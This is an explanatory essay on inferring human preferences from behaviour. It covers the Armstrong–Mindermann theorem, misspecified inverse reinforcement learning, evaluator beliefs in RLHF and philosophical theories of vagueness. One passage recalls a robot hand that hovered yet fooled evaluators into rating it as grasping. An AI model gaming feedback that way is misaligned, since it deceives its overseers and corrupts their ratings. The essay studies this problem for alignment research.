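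The noisy model is still appealing to researchers because mistakes carry information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning and whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only this learner's preferred action in each situation, and nothing about how the other actions compare. If people instead choose each option with probability proportional to exp(βR), how often they choose a bad option also reveals how bad it is. However, to get these proportions exactly right, a person would have to know the exact value of every option, which is a strange assumption for a model that is supposed to explain people's mistakes.

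### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem in the smoker's case is general and not limited to one formula. They describe a person by two components. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

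They also give the AI a large advantage, because it already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. It can predict every action, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. It still has to find out which pair produced the policy, and the argument that it can't is as follows.

1. Every reward function fits. Take any R at all and combine it with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The pair is compatible, so behaviour rules out no reward function.
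2. Caution does not solve this. By an earlier theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues, whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest shortfall possible.
3. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward function yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself.
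4. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a few extra lines of code will construct them from π. One has a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward.
5. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the mirror image is about as simple as the original.

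For the parent who clears the floor every evening, the compatible pairs include these:

| Pair | What the parent wants | How the parent decides |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | A clear floor, among many other things | Sensibly, with ordinary lapses |
| (−p, −R) | The exact opposite of all those things | By working against those wants, with the same lapses |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | By following a fixed script |
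| (p_g, R_π) | To perform exactly the actions they perform | By taking the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly the actions they perform | By taking the lowest immediate reward |

Here the AI knows the person's behaviour in every situation from the start, yet it still can't tell a parent who wants a clear floor from one who wants the opposite. This is worse than the trouble with huskies and snow, where a single photograph of a husky on snow could separate the two rules. It is also worse than the ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number is harmless because it doesn't change what anyone would choose, and other ambiguities disappear if an observer can watch someone act optimally in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the AI's problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about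 what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

### The part that is still a conjecture

The steps above assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name and so counts as simple. Under that assumption, the steps show that Occam's razor does not single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that Occam's razor favours the absurd pairs, which requires the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this but do not prove it, and they call it a conjecture.

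Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that a sensible pair has to describe people's biases in detail, while an absurd pair does not. In a well-known anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this effect for every person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An absurd pair can leave all this out. If a parent is assumed to want nothing, for instance, none of their actions counts as a mistake, so there are no biases to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann add that human judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of risky choices disagreed about which answer was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument.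 Picking one sensible pair therefore involves many choices that the behaviour does not settle.

This is suggestive, but the sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest one available, because human behaviour is complicated too. If the brain produces behaviour by planning towards goals, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain the sensible pair. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because specifying them requires specifying the behaviour. The best answer is that the sensible pair determines the biases as well as the behaviour. Unless a short rule can extract the biases from the behaviour, a program that specifies both must be longer than one that specifies only the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

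Even if the sensible pair of planner and reward function were as simple as possible, the opposite reward function, paired with a planner that acts against it, would explain the same behaviour and be about as simple. Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores rewards does just as well when programs are penalised for longer running times. Requiring a simple reward function is no better, because the simplest reward function is zero everywhere.

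### What has to be assumed

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a normative assumption, which links the two and which behaviour itself cannot confirm. One such assumption is that people are at least weakly rational. It is simple to state and rules out the mirror-image explanation, in which people have the opposite preferences and consistently act against them. Many strange pairings of preferences and decision-making remain, however, because someone can always apply one absurd explanation to half of all situations and a different one to the other half.

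People's own statements are an obvious source of further assumptions. An AI that treats expressions of regret as accurate would infer that the smoker who says "I shouldn't have done that" every morning prefers not to smoke. But people sometimes lie or deceive themselves. The post *Normative assumptions* considers training an AI to discount such statements, using examples labelled as lies or partial truths. It points out that the labels would also come from people. Someone who misleads others about being racist may well mislead them about being honest too.

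The post's more interesting suggestion is that judgements of rationality are mostly judgements about what doesn't matter. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to want something else. A random number is not a good reason to pay more for chocolate. To see how this works, imagine three situations in which the same person pays different amounts for the same product:

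- The person has just heard a high or a low number that has nothing to do with the product.
- The seller has just complimented or insulted the person.
- The seller has done so knowing that the whole exchange, including the sale, will be broadcast to the world.

The post classes the effect of the random number as a bias, the public reaction as perfectly rational, and the private reaction to an insult as somewhere in between. The change in behaviour could be identical in all three cases. People judge them differently because they regard emotions and reputation as genuine sources of preference. One reader commented that somebody might enjoy being influenced by random numbers and gladly pay for the experience. Ruling this out requires an account of what kinds of things people care about, and behaviour alone doesn't provide one.

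The same question comes up when somebody tampers with behaviour. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a button marked X, and then switches to another. Pressing X might give the agent information it wants to act on, or it might override what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give manipulative advertising as a human example. A system that shows such advertisements and sees people buy the product could conclude that they like it. To attribute the purchase to manipulation, it would need an assumption about which influences leave a person's preferences intact.

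Looking inside a person could help determine their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house of kings and tens, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Different calculations would lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, one version would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they were above one half, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call if they were below one half. Anyone could read her preferences off the code, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really represented that. The parts of a brain have no such labels, so somebody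 has to decide what each part represents.

### When the model of the person is wrong

An engineer can't confirm a model of how people decide just by checking it against their behaviour. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans explain that machine learning is good at accurately predicting what it can observe, but that this doesn't ensure correct values for hidden quantities such as preferences. All three accounts of the smoker, for example, would correctly predict what the smoker does.

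*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much harm a slightly wrong model does, covering the most common models of behaviour. When the noisy-choice model is right, including its β, several reward functions still fit the behaviour, but they all rank every possible policy in the same order as long as the environment stays the same. The model that assumes perfect decisions reveals less, even when it is right, because it identifies the best policy but usually not the ranking of the rest.

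The trouble starts when the AI uses what it has learned in new circumstances. One source of ambiguity shows why. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Over a long run of behaviour, each added amount cancels against the next, until only −Φ of the starting situation is left. No choice can change that, so a person would act in the same way with or without the addition.

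Suppose that Φ is 1,000 whenever the hall light is on and 0 otherwise, and that a family discounts at 0.99. If a robot learns the altered reward function from them but plans with a discount factor of 0.98, the additions no longer cancel. Every step that ends with the light on earns an extra (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10, as much as the clear floor earned in the earlier example. The robot could keep the light on and neglect the toys. Moving the two discount factors closer together doesn't remove the danger, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. Chance outcomes cause a similar problem. Behaviour reveals only the average reward of an action, not how that reward is divided between lucky and unlucky results, and the division matters when the odds change.

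Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. Whenever the discount factor or the workings of the environment change in a way that matters, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1. If an engineer gets the person's discount factor even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. This matters because engineers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. There is also much evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate. They give extra weight to the immediate future, which may be why someone can sincerely plan in the morning to quit smoking and then smoke that evening.

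Mistakes about how people choose are sometimes harmless. If the engineer has the size of β wrong but everything else right, the inferred ranking of policies is still correct. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error the noisy-choice model can tolerate and still give the correct ranking. Identifying only the best behaviour requires less: the person must choose the best action in each situation more often than any other. A smoker who really wants to quit but lights up 7 times in 10 fails even this condition.

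These results describe the worst case, with unlimited data. A reward function with a huge hidden bonus for the hall light is possible, but a program that favours modest rewards would be unlikely to choose it. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors and found that better models reduced them. Improving the models is therefore worthwhile, but a nearly correct model is not guaranteed to give nearly correct preferences.

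Another approach is to change how people give feedback instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can get people to express their preferences more as the algorithm's model assumes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's evaluations of what it does.) If this works, the algorithm's assumption becomes more accurate while people are giving feedback, but their behaviour elsewhere would be as hard to interpret as before.

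### What the evaluator thinks happened

People who give feedback may also be wrong about what they are judging, like the evaluators who thought the hovering robot hand had grasped its object. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback based on what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator is known to have believed that the grasp succeeded, a good rating is evidence that they value grasping, and the robot can learn to grasp.

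In their model, a person judges events by their features, such as "grasped" or "hovering". Let λ_ω be how strongly feature ω is really present, ε_ω how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R_ω how much the evaluator values it. Then

true value = Σ_ω λ_ω R_ω and rating = Σ_ω ε_ω R_ω.

The AI has to infer the true values from the ratings. Suppose that every video from the front camera looks like a grasp, so the evaluator always believes "grasped" is 1 and "hovering" is 0. A rating of 10 then shows that grasping is worth 10, but no number of such ratings can show what hovering is worth. If a side camera let the evaluator recognise some attempts as hovering, the ratings of those attempts would reveal the missing value. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the videos cover, in a precise linear sense, the combinations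 of features that can occur.

This separates two things that ordinary feedback training treats as one, but the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann still applies. An evaluator who saw that the hand was hovering and liked it would give the same good rating. To rule out that explanation, the AI needs to know what the evaluator believed, and Lang and Forré assume that it does. They accept that nobody has a list of the features people think in, so they prove that a looser model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building the looser model from a large pretrained AI model, but leave testing this to future work.

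### Can an AI learn the assumptions?

People work out each other's preferences all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. Friends of the smoker don't seriously consider that the smoker wants nothing, or wants the opposite of everything. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. If people share these assumptions, perhaps an AI can learn them from people.

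Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes how an AI might succeed in learning preferences. Engineers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring that counts as a bias, to give the AI a rough idea of what preferences, beliefs and biases are. The AI can then make sense of psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain far more information than the engineers could label. Without the labels, the AI could treat all this writing as just more behaviour to predict, rather than as information about people's preferences, beliefs and biases.

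In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few labelled examples won't separate preferences from biases. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, since both make a person pay more for one thing than another, whereas racial bias and hindsight bias look nothing like anchoring or each other. The brain also reuses its parts. Moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. An AI might therefore learn categories that match the labelled examples and then go wrong on unfamiliar cases. Greater intelligence would not correct this, just as it would not help an image classifier with too few examples to settle ambiguous pictures. Copying the human ability to interpret other people doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone would first have to identify that ability among everything else the brain does.

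In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. The smoker lights a cigarette but approves of refraining. If preferences stay the same while biases differ between acting and approving, a mismatch between action and approval shows where there is a bias. Armstrong found this useful. It could reduce the number of assumptions an AI needs, though Martin didn't expect it to remove the need for labelled examples. It also depends on an assumption about approval, since people may approve of things merely to look good.

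The reply works well against the theorem's most absurd explanations. Language models have now trained on the kind of writing Armstrong had in mind, and they readily understand that somebody can keep smoking and still want to quit. In ordinary cases like this, the optimistic scenario seems closer to the truth. But an AI may still be unable to learn precisely how strong each bias is, and the results of Skalse and Abate suggest that such precision may matter a good deal.

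The reply also fails where people don't share an assumption. Nearly everyone agrees that a random number shouldn't affect how much someone pays for chocolate, but people may well disagree about a customer who pays less after a private insult. Some observers would think wounded pride got in the way of a good purchase, while others would see a reasonable wish not to reward rudeness. The customer may not know which it was. *Normative assumptions* concedes that different people and cultures would resolve such cases very differently, and an AI that learned from all of them would learn the disagreement too.

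## Uncertainty, fuzziness and extrapolation choices

When a customer pays less after a private insult, an observer in the shop can't tell whether the customer is acting on a settled view. The customer may, for example, have decided years ago not to reward rude shopkeepers and never mentioned it. A frank conversation would reveal that decision, and so would a detailed enough account of the customer's brain. But the customer may never have settled whether an insult ought to affect a price, in which case there is no decision to reveal.

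Armstrong's remark that complete knowledge would not remove fuzziness suggests a test for fuzziness in a question about what somebody wants. The test is whether an observer could answer the question if they knew every fact about the world, everything that follows logically from those facts, and every detail of the person's brain.

If facts and logic settle what someone wants, then a person who can't say what they want is merely uncertain, and more knowledge could help them. Logic is included because people often don't know what follows from facts they already have. For example, someone who wants the cheapest of forty phone contracts may have every price in front of them and still not know which contract they want.

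If the observer could not answer either, the preference itself is fuzzy. Armstrong used the word inconsistently. In the comments on the April post, fuzziness was a feature of a concept, and in the later post it was the AI's way of dealing with such a feature. The word is clearer if it means only the lack of a settled answer, because engineers can choose what the robot does if the parents have no view about the castle, but not whether they have one.

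That decision is an extrapolation choice, meaning a decision about how to generalise from examples when the examples don't determine the answer. Engineers make many such choices when they build an image classifier, including the size of the network, the photographs it trains on, and whether to adjust it after a disappointing first run. Some of these choices affect how tightly the boundary fits around the examples of "dog", and whether the network forces ambiguous pictures into one category or leaves them ambiguous. Others have little to do with how sharp or fuzzy the boundaries are. Armstrong mentions precautions against adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a panda altered slightly so that a network classifies it as a gibbon.

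Extrapolation desiderata are the properties people want these choices to have. For the household robot, "treat both children's games alike" is a desideratum, and "ask first if the parents' past answers split more evenly than 70 to 30" is a choice that might or might not satisfy it. People can also have desiderata about how to model their desiderata, and they can be wrong about their desiderata in ways they would want corrected. Armstrong admits that getting this right is hard. A system that did so would have had to recognise adversarial examples as a problem before anybody had thought of them.

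Taken literally, the test would make almost every preference fuzzy, because neither behaviour nor the brain reveals preferences without normative assumptions. It becomes useful once somebody has fixed those assumptions. For example, if sincere regret counts as evidence of what someone wants, complete knowledge shows that the smoker wants to quit. Under the same assumption, there may still be no answer to what the parents in front of the castle want.

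### A hundred introductions to population ethics

Armstrong's main example is a person who has never given any real thought to population ethics, which *Population Ethics* describes as the study of moral problems that arise when actions affect who is born, how many people are born and how well they live. The total view ranks populations by the total amount of well-being in them, and the average view ranks them by the average. Armstrong's example of a compromise puts everyone who ever lives in order from the worst off to the best off, with lifetime well-being u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and so on, and computes

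γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

where γ is a little below 1. The worst off count slightly more than the next worst off, and so on upwards. Armstrong doesn't endorse this formula as the truth about ethics and offers it only as an example.

Suppose a population has one person, whose lifetime well-being is 1,000, and γ is 0.99. Adding someone with a well-being of 900 is an improvement under the total view but not under the average view, because the average falls to 950. It is also an improvement under the compromise, whose score rises from 990 to about 1,871. If the new person's well-being is only 1, adding them is still an improvement under the total view, but not under the average view or the compromise, whose score falls to about 981.

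The total and average views rank outcomes the same way while the number of people stays fixed, because the average is the total divided by a constant. Even a lifetime of consistent judgements about people who already exist would therefore give no evidence about which view someone holds. The same ambiguity arises when a classifier learns to tell huskies from wolves using photos in which only the wolves are in snow, except that here nobody can look up the right label.

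In the example, engineers run a hundred reasonable simulations in which somebody introduces the person to the subject, varying the presentation slightly. The person endorses the total view in 45 of them, the average view in 15 and the compromise in 40. Armstrong stipulates that this is all there is to know about the person's potential opinions, and says it is up to us to define the person's "actual" opinion.

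The figures already depend on which presentations somebody judged reasonable, and a different selection might have produced 40-20-40. Armstrong also sets aside the person's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what their preferences should be or how to combine them. For example, the person might want to hold the simplest view, or the one they would endorse after hearing the arguments in their best order. However, Armstrong expects meta-preferences to be ambiguous in much the same way. He also says that percentages for moral theories are not a realistic starting point, because people begin with examples and partial preferences.

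### What the AI does with the result

Suppose an AI has to choose between three possible futures. Each view gives each future a score, and engineers have normalised the scores (put them on a common scale, here from 0 to 1). The scores are invented for illustration.

| Future | Total | Average | Compromise | Sum weighted 45-15-40 | Equal weights | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
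| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

If the engineers round the person's opinion to the most common view, the AI picks A, which is worthless on the average view and poor on the compromise. With weights of 45-15-40, it picks C. It picks B narrowly with equal weights, and also if it judges each future by its lowest score. The AI knows the same facts about the person in every case, but each of the three futures wins under at least one rule.

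Armstrong considers all these rules valid, since the set-up doesn't determine how to resolve the ambiguity. He suggests equal weights or a smooth minimum to engineers who worry that value is fragile, meaning that neglecting one thing people care about could spoil an otherwise good future.

A strict minimum ignores everything except the lowest score. A smooth minimum takes all the scores into account but gives extra weight to the low ones. One version is

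S = Σ wᵢ e^(−kUᵢ) Uᵢ / Σ wᵢ e^(−kUᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the score on view i, wᵢ is the weight of that view (0.45, 0.15 or 0.40), and k sets how strongly low scores count. With k at 0, this is the ordinary weighted sum, and C wins. With k at 1, C is barely ahead, at 0.69 against 0.67 for B. With k at 2, B wins by 0.66 to 0.53. As k grows, the result approaches the strict minimum. No number of further simulations would tell the engineers what k should be.

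In this version, lowering a score can also raise the overall result. With k at 2, lowering A's score on the total view from 1 to 0.9 raises A's overall result from 0.294 to 0.299, because the score's weight rises faster than its value falls. Other smooth minimums avoid this, so the engineers have to choose a formula as well as a value for k.

Whether to combine values with a sum or a minimum depends on what a person is trading off. For reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction, Armstrong is happy to add up the two values, even if this means working on only one of them. For being generous and reading interesting books, he would prefer something like a smooth minimum, because he would complain if he never did one or the other again.

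The choice of future also depends on how the scores are normalised. Adding the same amount to every score on the average view would change nothing for someone who holds that view, and it would not change which future has the highest weighted sum. But if the engineers add 0.6 to each of those scores, the lowest score for C becomes 0.7 and the strict minimum picks C instead of B. Rescaling can change the weighted sum's choice. If they triple the scores on the average view, it picks B, with 0.86 against 0.83 for C.

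*Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* discusses this problem for an AI that tries to raise the lowest score among many utility functions. If one function always gives much lower scores than the others, the AI focuses on that one and neglects the rest. Setting every function to 0 for the current world helps, but some may be much harder to raise above 0 than others, and the AI would still devote most of its resources to those. A commenter there suggested a soft minimum as a possible remedy.

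Armstrong gives three reasons for keeping several views. Engineers may believe that a mixture is a good way to resolve competing values. They may think it too dangerous to let an AI resolve their uncertainty about the right answer. Or they may want protection against Goodhart's law, without believing that the fuzziness is real. Engineers could want a mixture for safety even if the person had a definite preference that nobody had discovered, so an AI's fuzzy goal is not evidence that the preferences behind it are fuzzy.

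### Theories of vagueness

Armstrong's distinction assumes that some questions have no answer, even for a perfectly informed observer. Philosophers have long disputed this, usually with examples like "tall", "bald" and "heap" rather than preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a borderline case of obesity when judged by eye, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that is inconclusive, consult charts of weight for height. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle whether he is obese.

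In a 1902 dictionary entry, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of vagueness to the speaker's indeterminate "habits of language" and explicitly not to anyone's ignorance. Armstrong told Wei Dai something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we should expect absolute borderline cases in unfamiliar circumstances, because people don't develop criteria for decisions they have never had to make. This describes a person's first encounter with population ethics well.

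The main difficulty is the sorites paradox. A one-day-old human is a child, and someone who is a child one day still seems to be a child the next. Repeating this step 36,499 times leads to the conclusion that a person of nearly 100 is a child. The step must therefore be false, which in standard logic means that a person stops being a child overnight after some number of days.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, holds that "child", "tall" and "heap" all have sharp boundaries, but that people can't know where they are. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes the view as holding that exactly one sharp interpretation of the language is correct, and that people's use of the language determines which. On this view, a slight change in how distant strangers talk could move the boundary of "tall" by a millimetre, so anyone who guesses the boundary correctly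 is only lucky. Borderline cases would then be a matter of ignorance, and fuzziness would be a kind of uncertainty.

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, takes the opposite position. People don't want to answer yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". They are also reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because they don't know. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would be just as reluctant, because either answer would mislead the listener about how much water it contains.

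Dorr imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 percent full. If asked whether it is at least 65 percent full, they should say "I don't know." If asked whether it is pretty full, they would do better to say "sort of," because "I don't know" would wrongly suggest that they can't see the glass properly. A household robot could use this difference. A parent who says "I don't know, I haven't seen how much is on the floor" is reporting uncertainty, while one who looks at the castle and says "sort of" may be reporting fuzziness. Dorr acknowledges that this theory conflicts with the principle, which almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts, that nobody can know a statement to be true if it is indeterminate whether it is true.

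Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, also denies that ignorance is the explanation. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A statement is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. A borderline statement is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. The same idea applies to the three futures, with each moral view as one way of making "better" precise. "One of these futures is the best" is true, because every view has a favourite. But the views disagree about which future is better in every pair, so it is not true of A, B or C that it is the best. If there were a fourth future with scores of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.2, the AI could reject it because C is better on every view, but it would still be left with A, B and C.

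Degree theories allow statements to be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. "This man is tall" might be true to degree 0.5 for a man of 180 centimetres. Dubois, Esteva and colleagues, in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, warn against confusing degrees of truth with degrees of uncertainty. Reading the hundred simulations as showing that the total view is right for the person to degree 0.45 would risk that confusion. The paper identifies six situations that produce borderline cases. In one, the property itself comes in degrees, as youth does. In another, several people each draw a sharp line but in different places, and an observer records what proportion of them would include a given case.

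Armstrong's example belongs with the cases where people draw different lines. Every simulated introduction ends in a definite endorsement, and 0.45 is the proportion that went to the total view. None of the simulated people thinks the total view is 45 percent right. An average of sharp answers can easily be mistaken for a degree of truth. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, models "tall" by supposing that the threshold varies around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that a man exceeds the threshold then rises smoothly with his height, from 50 percent at 180 centimetres to about 84 percent at 185, even though the threshold is sharp each time.

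### If the boundary exists but nobody can find it

If Williamson is right, an observer who knew every fact would know exactly where "tall" begins, so Armstrong's claim would be wrong about ordinary vague words. That wouldn't show that the claim is wrong about preferences.

Williamson would say that, before any of the introductions, "this person prefers the total view" is either true or false, however vague the word "prefers" may be. But it may be false, and so may the corresponding sentences about the average view and the compromise, since standard logic is consistent with a person having no opinion. A perfectly informed observer would then know that the person has no preference, and the engineers would still have to decide what the AI should do. Epistemicism is therefore no objection to this kind of fuzziness, which consists of a missing preference rather than a missing fact.

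Epistemicism causes more trouble when it is unclear whether someone has a preference at all. A parent who answers "leave it" on six evenings out of ten could be a borderline case of preferring to leave castles standing. If Williamson is right, there is a fact about whether this parent has the preference, and the robot is uncertain about it. But it would be strange for the robot's behaviour to depend on this fact, which is partly determined by how millions of strangers use the word "prefer". A small change in their usage could alter the fact without any change in the family. Robert Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, thinks that epistemicism has special difficulty explaining why moral concepts are as stable as they are. A family could raise a similar objection if its robot changed its behaviour because of how other people talk.

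An AI may also be able to know where the boundary lies. According to Yli-Vakkuri (2016), a borderline case on Williamson's theory is one where a special kind of obstacle keeps us, and creatures relevantly like us, from knowing the answer. An AI that could keep track of how everyone uses a word might not be relevantly like us, and it could then discover that the parent does, strictly speaking, prefer to leave castles standing. The parent would have no way to check this and little reason to defer to it.

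Armstrong's distinction between uncertainty and fuzziness holds when a person has no preference at all, even under epistemicism, the view that vague terms have sharp boundaries we can't know. When a preference is half-formed, epistemicism implies that there is a fact we don't know, so the case is really one of uncertainty, though engineers could still have good reasons to treat it as fuzzy.

If fuzziness were just uncertainty, the usual rules for uncertain decisions might cover it. Williams tests this with an example about a promise. At a party, you said something to Mary about voting for her, and you have since learned that Fred has better policies. You remember exactly what you said and how much you had drunk, but your remark was a borderline case of promising. On the epistemicist theory, you either promised or you didn't, and you can't know which.

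Even then, what you should do depends on what kind of thing you are ignorant of. Suppose an action is worth 1 if some vague condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and you think the two equally likely. If you are ignorant of an ordinary fact, the action has an expected value of 0.5, and you should prefer an alternative worth 0.8. If you are ignorant of what is morally valuable, Williams argues, you shouldn't average over the possibilities. The action is then worth either 1 or 0, and you can't tell whether it is better than the alternative. Williams leans towards treating a vague moral rule as a matter of ordinary fact, but knows of no compelling argument either way.

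Rejecting epistemicism leads to different decision rules. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) proposes that a rational person should resolve the indeterminacy by an arbitrary choice, which then constrains later ones. An AI that followed this rule might settle on the average view, pick B, and stick to that view in later decisions. It would never pick a future because of a weighted sum. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* extends the theory to conflicts between values. In one example, a person can take a bag of goods to a charity for the homeless or to a charity for the arts. If there is no fact about how much art is worth a night of shelter, it is indeterminate which choice is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that such cases involve indeterminacy.

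Calling a question fuzzy too early risks missing its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snake's tail, which begins where the rib cage ends, although people ask where it begins as if the question had no answer. Similarly, a robot that treats the question about the castle as fuzzy may stop asking, when one more question might have revealed that the parents always keep a game that a child means to finish. If the robot instead treats a fuzzy question as uncertain, it will keep asking for an answer that nobody has. It also has no sharp line for telling the two kinds of question apart, because the term "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own.

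### Predicting the person

One commenter on Armstrong's second post objected, without relying on any theory of vagueness, that a mixture of utility functions may be a reasonable goal for an AI but can't also be its model of the person. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, an AI tries to satisfy a person's reward function without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. The AI uses its uncertainty about the reward function both to make decisions and to interpret and predict the person's behaviour, whereas fuzziness can only guide its decisions.

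The three futures show why. Suppose that in each simulation the person picks the future that their newly adopted view ranks highest. They pick A 45 times, B 15 times and C 40 times. The 45-15-40 sum is itself a utility function, and someone who maximised it would pick C every time. Treating the differences as noise doesn't help, because no value of β in the noisy-choice model fits these choices. A positive β makes options with higher scores more likely, so C should be the most common choice and A the least common, but the person picks A most often. A negative β reverses the order but still puts B in the middle, and the person picks B least often.

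A model in which the person follows the total view with probability 0.45, the average view with probability 0.15 and the compromise with probability 0.40 predicts the choices correctly. This model mixes three ways of choosing, but the AI's goal uses the same numbers to weight three scores, which leads to different recommendations.

The commenter then imagined the same variation spread over time, with someone acting on the total view on some days and on the average view on others. The commenter asked whether the AI should conclude that this person has two utility functions at different times, and combine them, or that the person is making mistakes on some of the days. In the hundred simulations, Armstrong assumed that slight changes in presentation didn't matter and that the AI should average them out. The AI has to learn this, and the commenter pointed out that teaching it may not be straightforward.

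Armstrong replied that his approach was based on the partial models in people's heads rather than on behaviour, which he and Mindermann had shown to be insufficient. This partly answers the objection, because the mixture doesn't have to predict anything if the AI finds the person's preferences in their mental models. But the AI still needs predictions to act, so it needs a separate model of the person to make them.

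In the comments on Armstrong's April post, Charlie Steiner observed that the most predictive model of a person might describe them as something like a collection of microscopic parts, with no wants. Steiner suggested that an AI should judge models of people partly by how well they predict and partly by other standards, which nobody had yet defined.

The critique of preference-based alignment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supports the commenter's premise, since it begins with the limits of rational choice theory as a description of how people behave. It also raises a problem for using the mixture as a goal, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. All the rules in the table that combine scores need a common scale. If total and average well-being don't have one, the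 engineers who normalised the scores invented it before they chose any weights.

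## How far preferences resemble image categories

Armstrong's comparison between preferences and photographs is an argument from analogy. He never set it out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Image classifiers and systems that learn preferences both start from a limited number of human examples.
2. The examples do not determine how to extend them to new cases.
3. People's verdicts are sometimes wrong by their own standards, so copying the verdicts is not enough.
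4. The designers' choices fill the gap.
5. Modelling those choices, and the fuzziness, therefore matters as much for preferences as for images.

Some people would go further and say that learning preferences and learning image categories are the same task. A comment on Charlie Steiner's critique, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), attributed this view to the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow. On this view, if alignment means learning and respecting human preferences, then object recognition is learning people's preferences about how to categorise images, and researchers have been working on alignment for decades. The commenter added that the same algorithms seem to work whether or not the problem is about human values.

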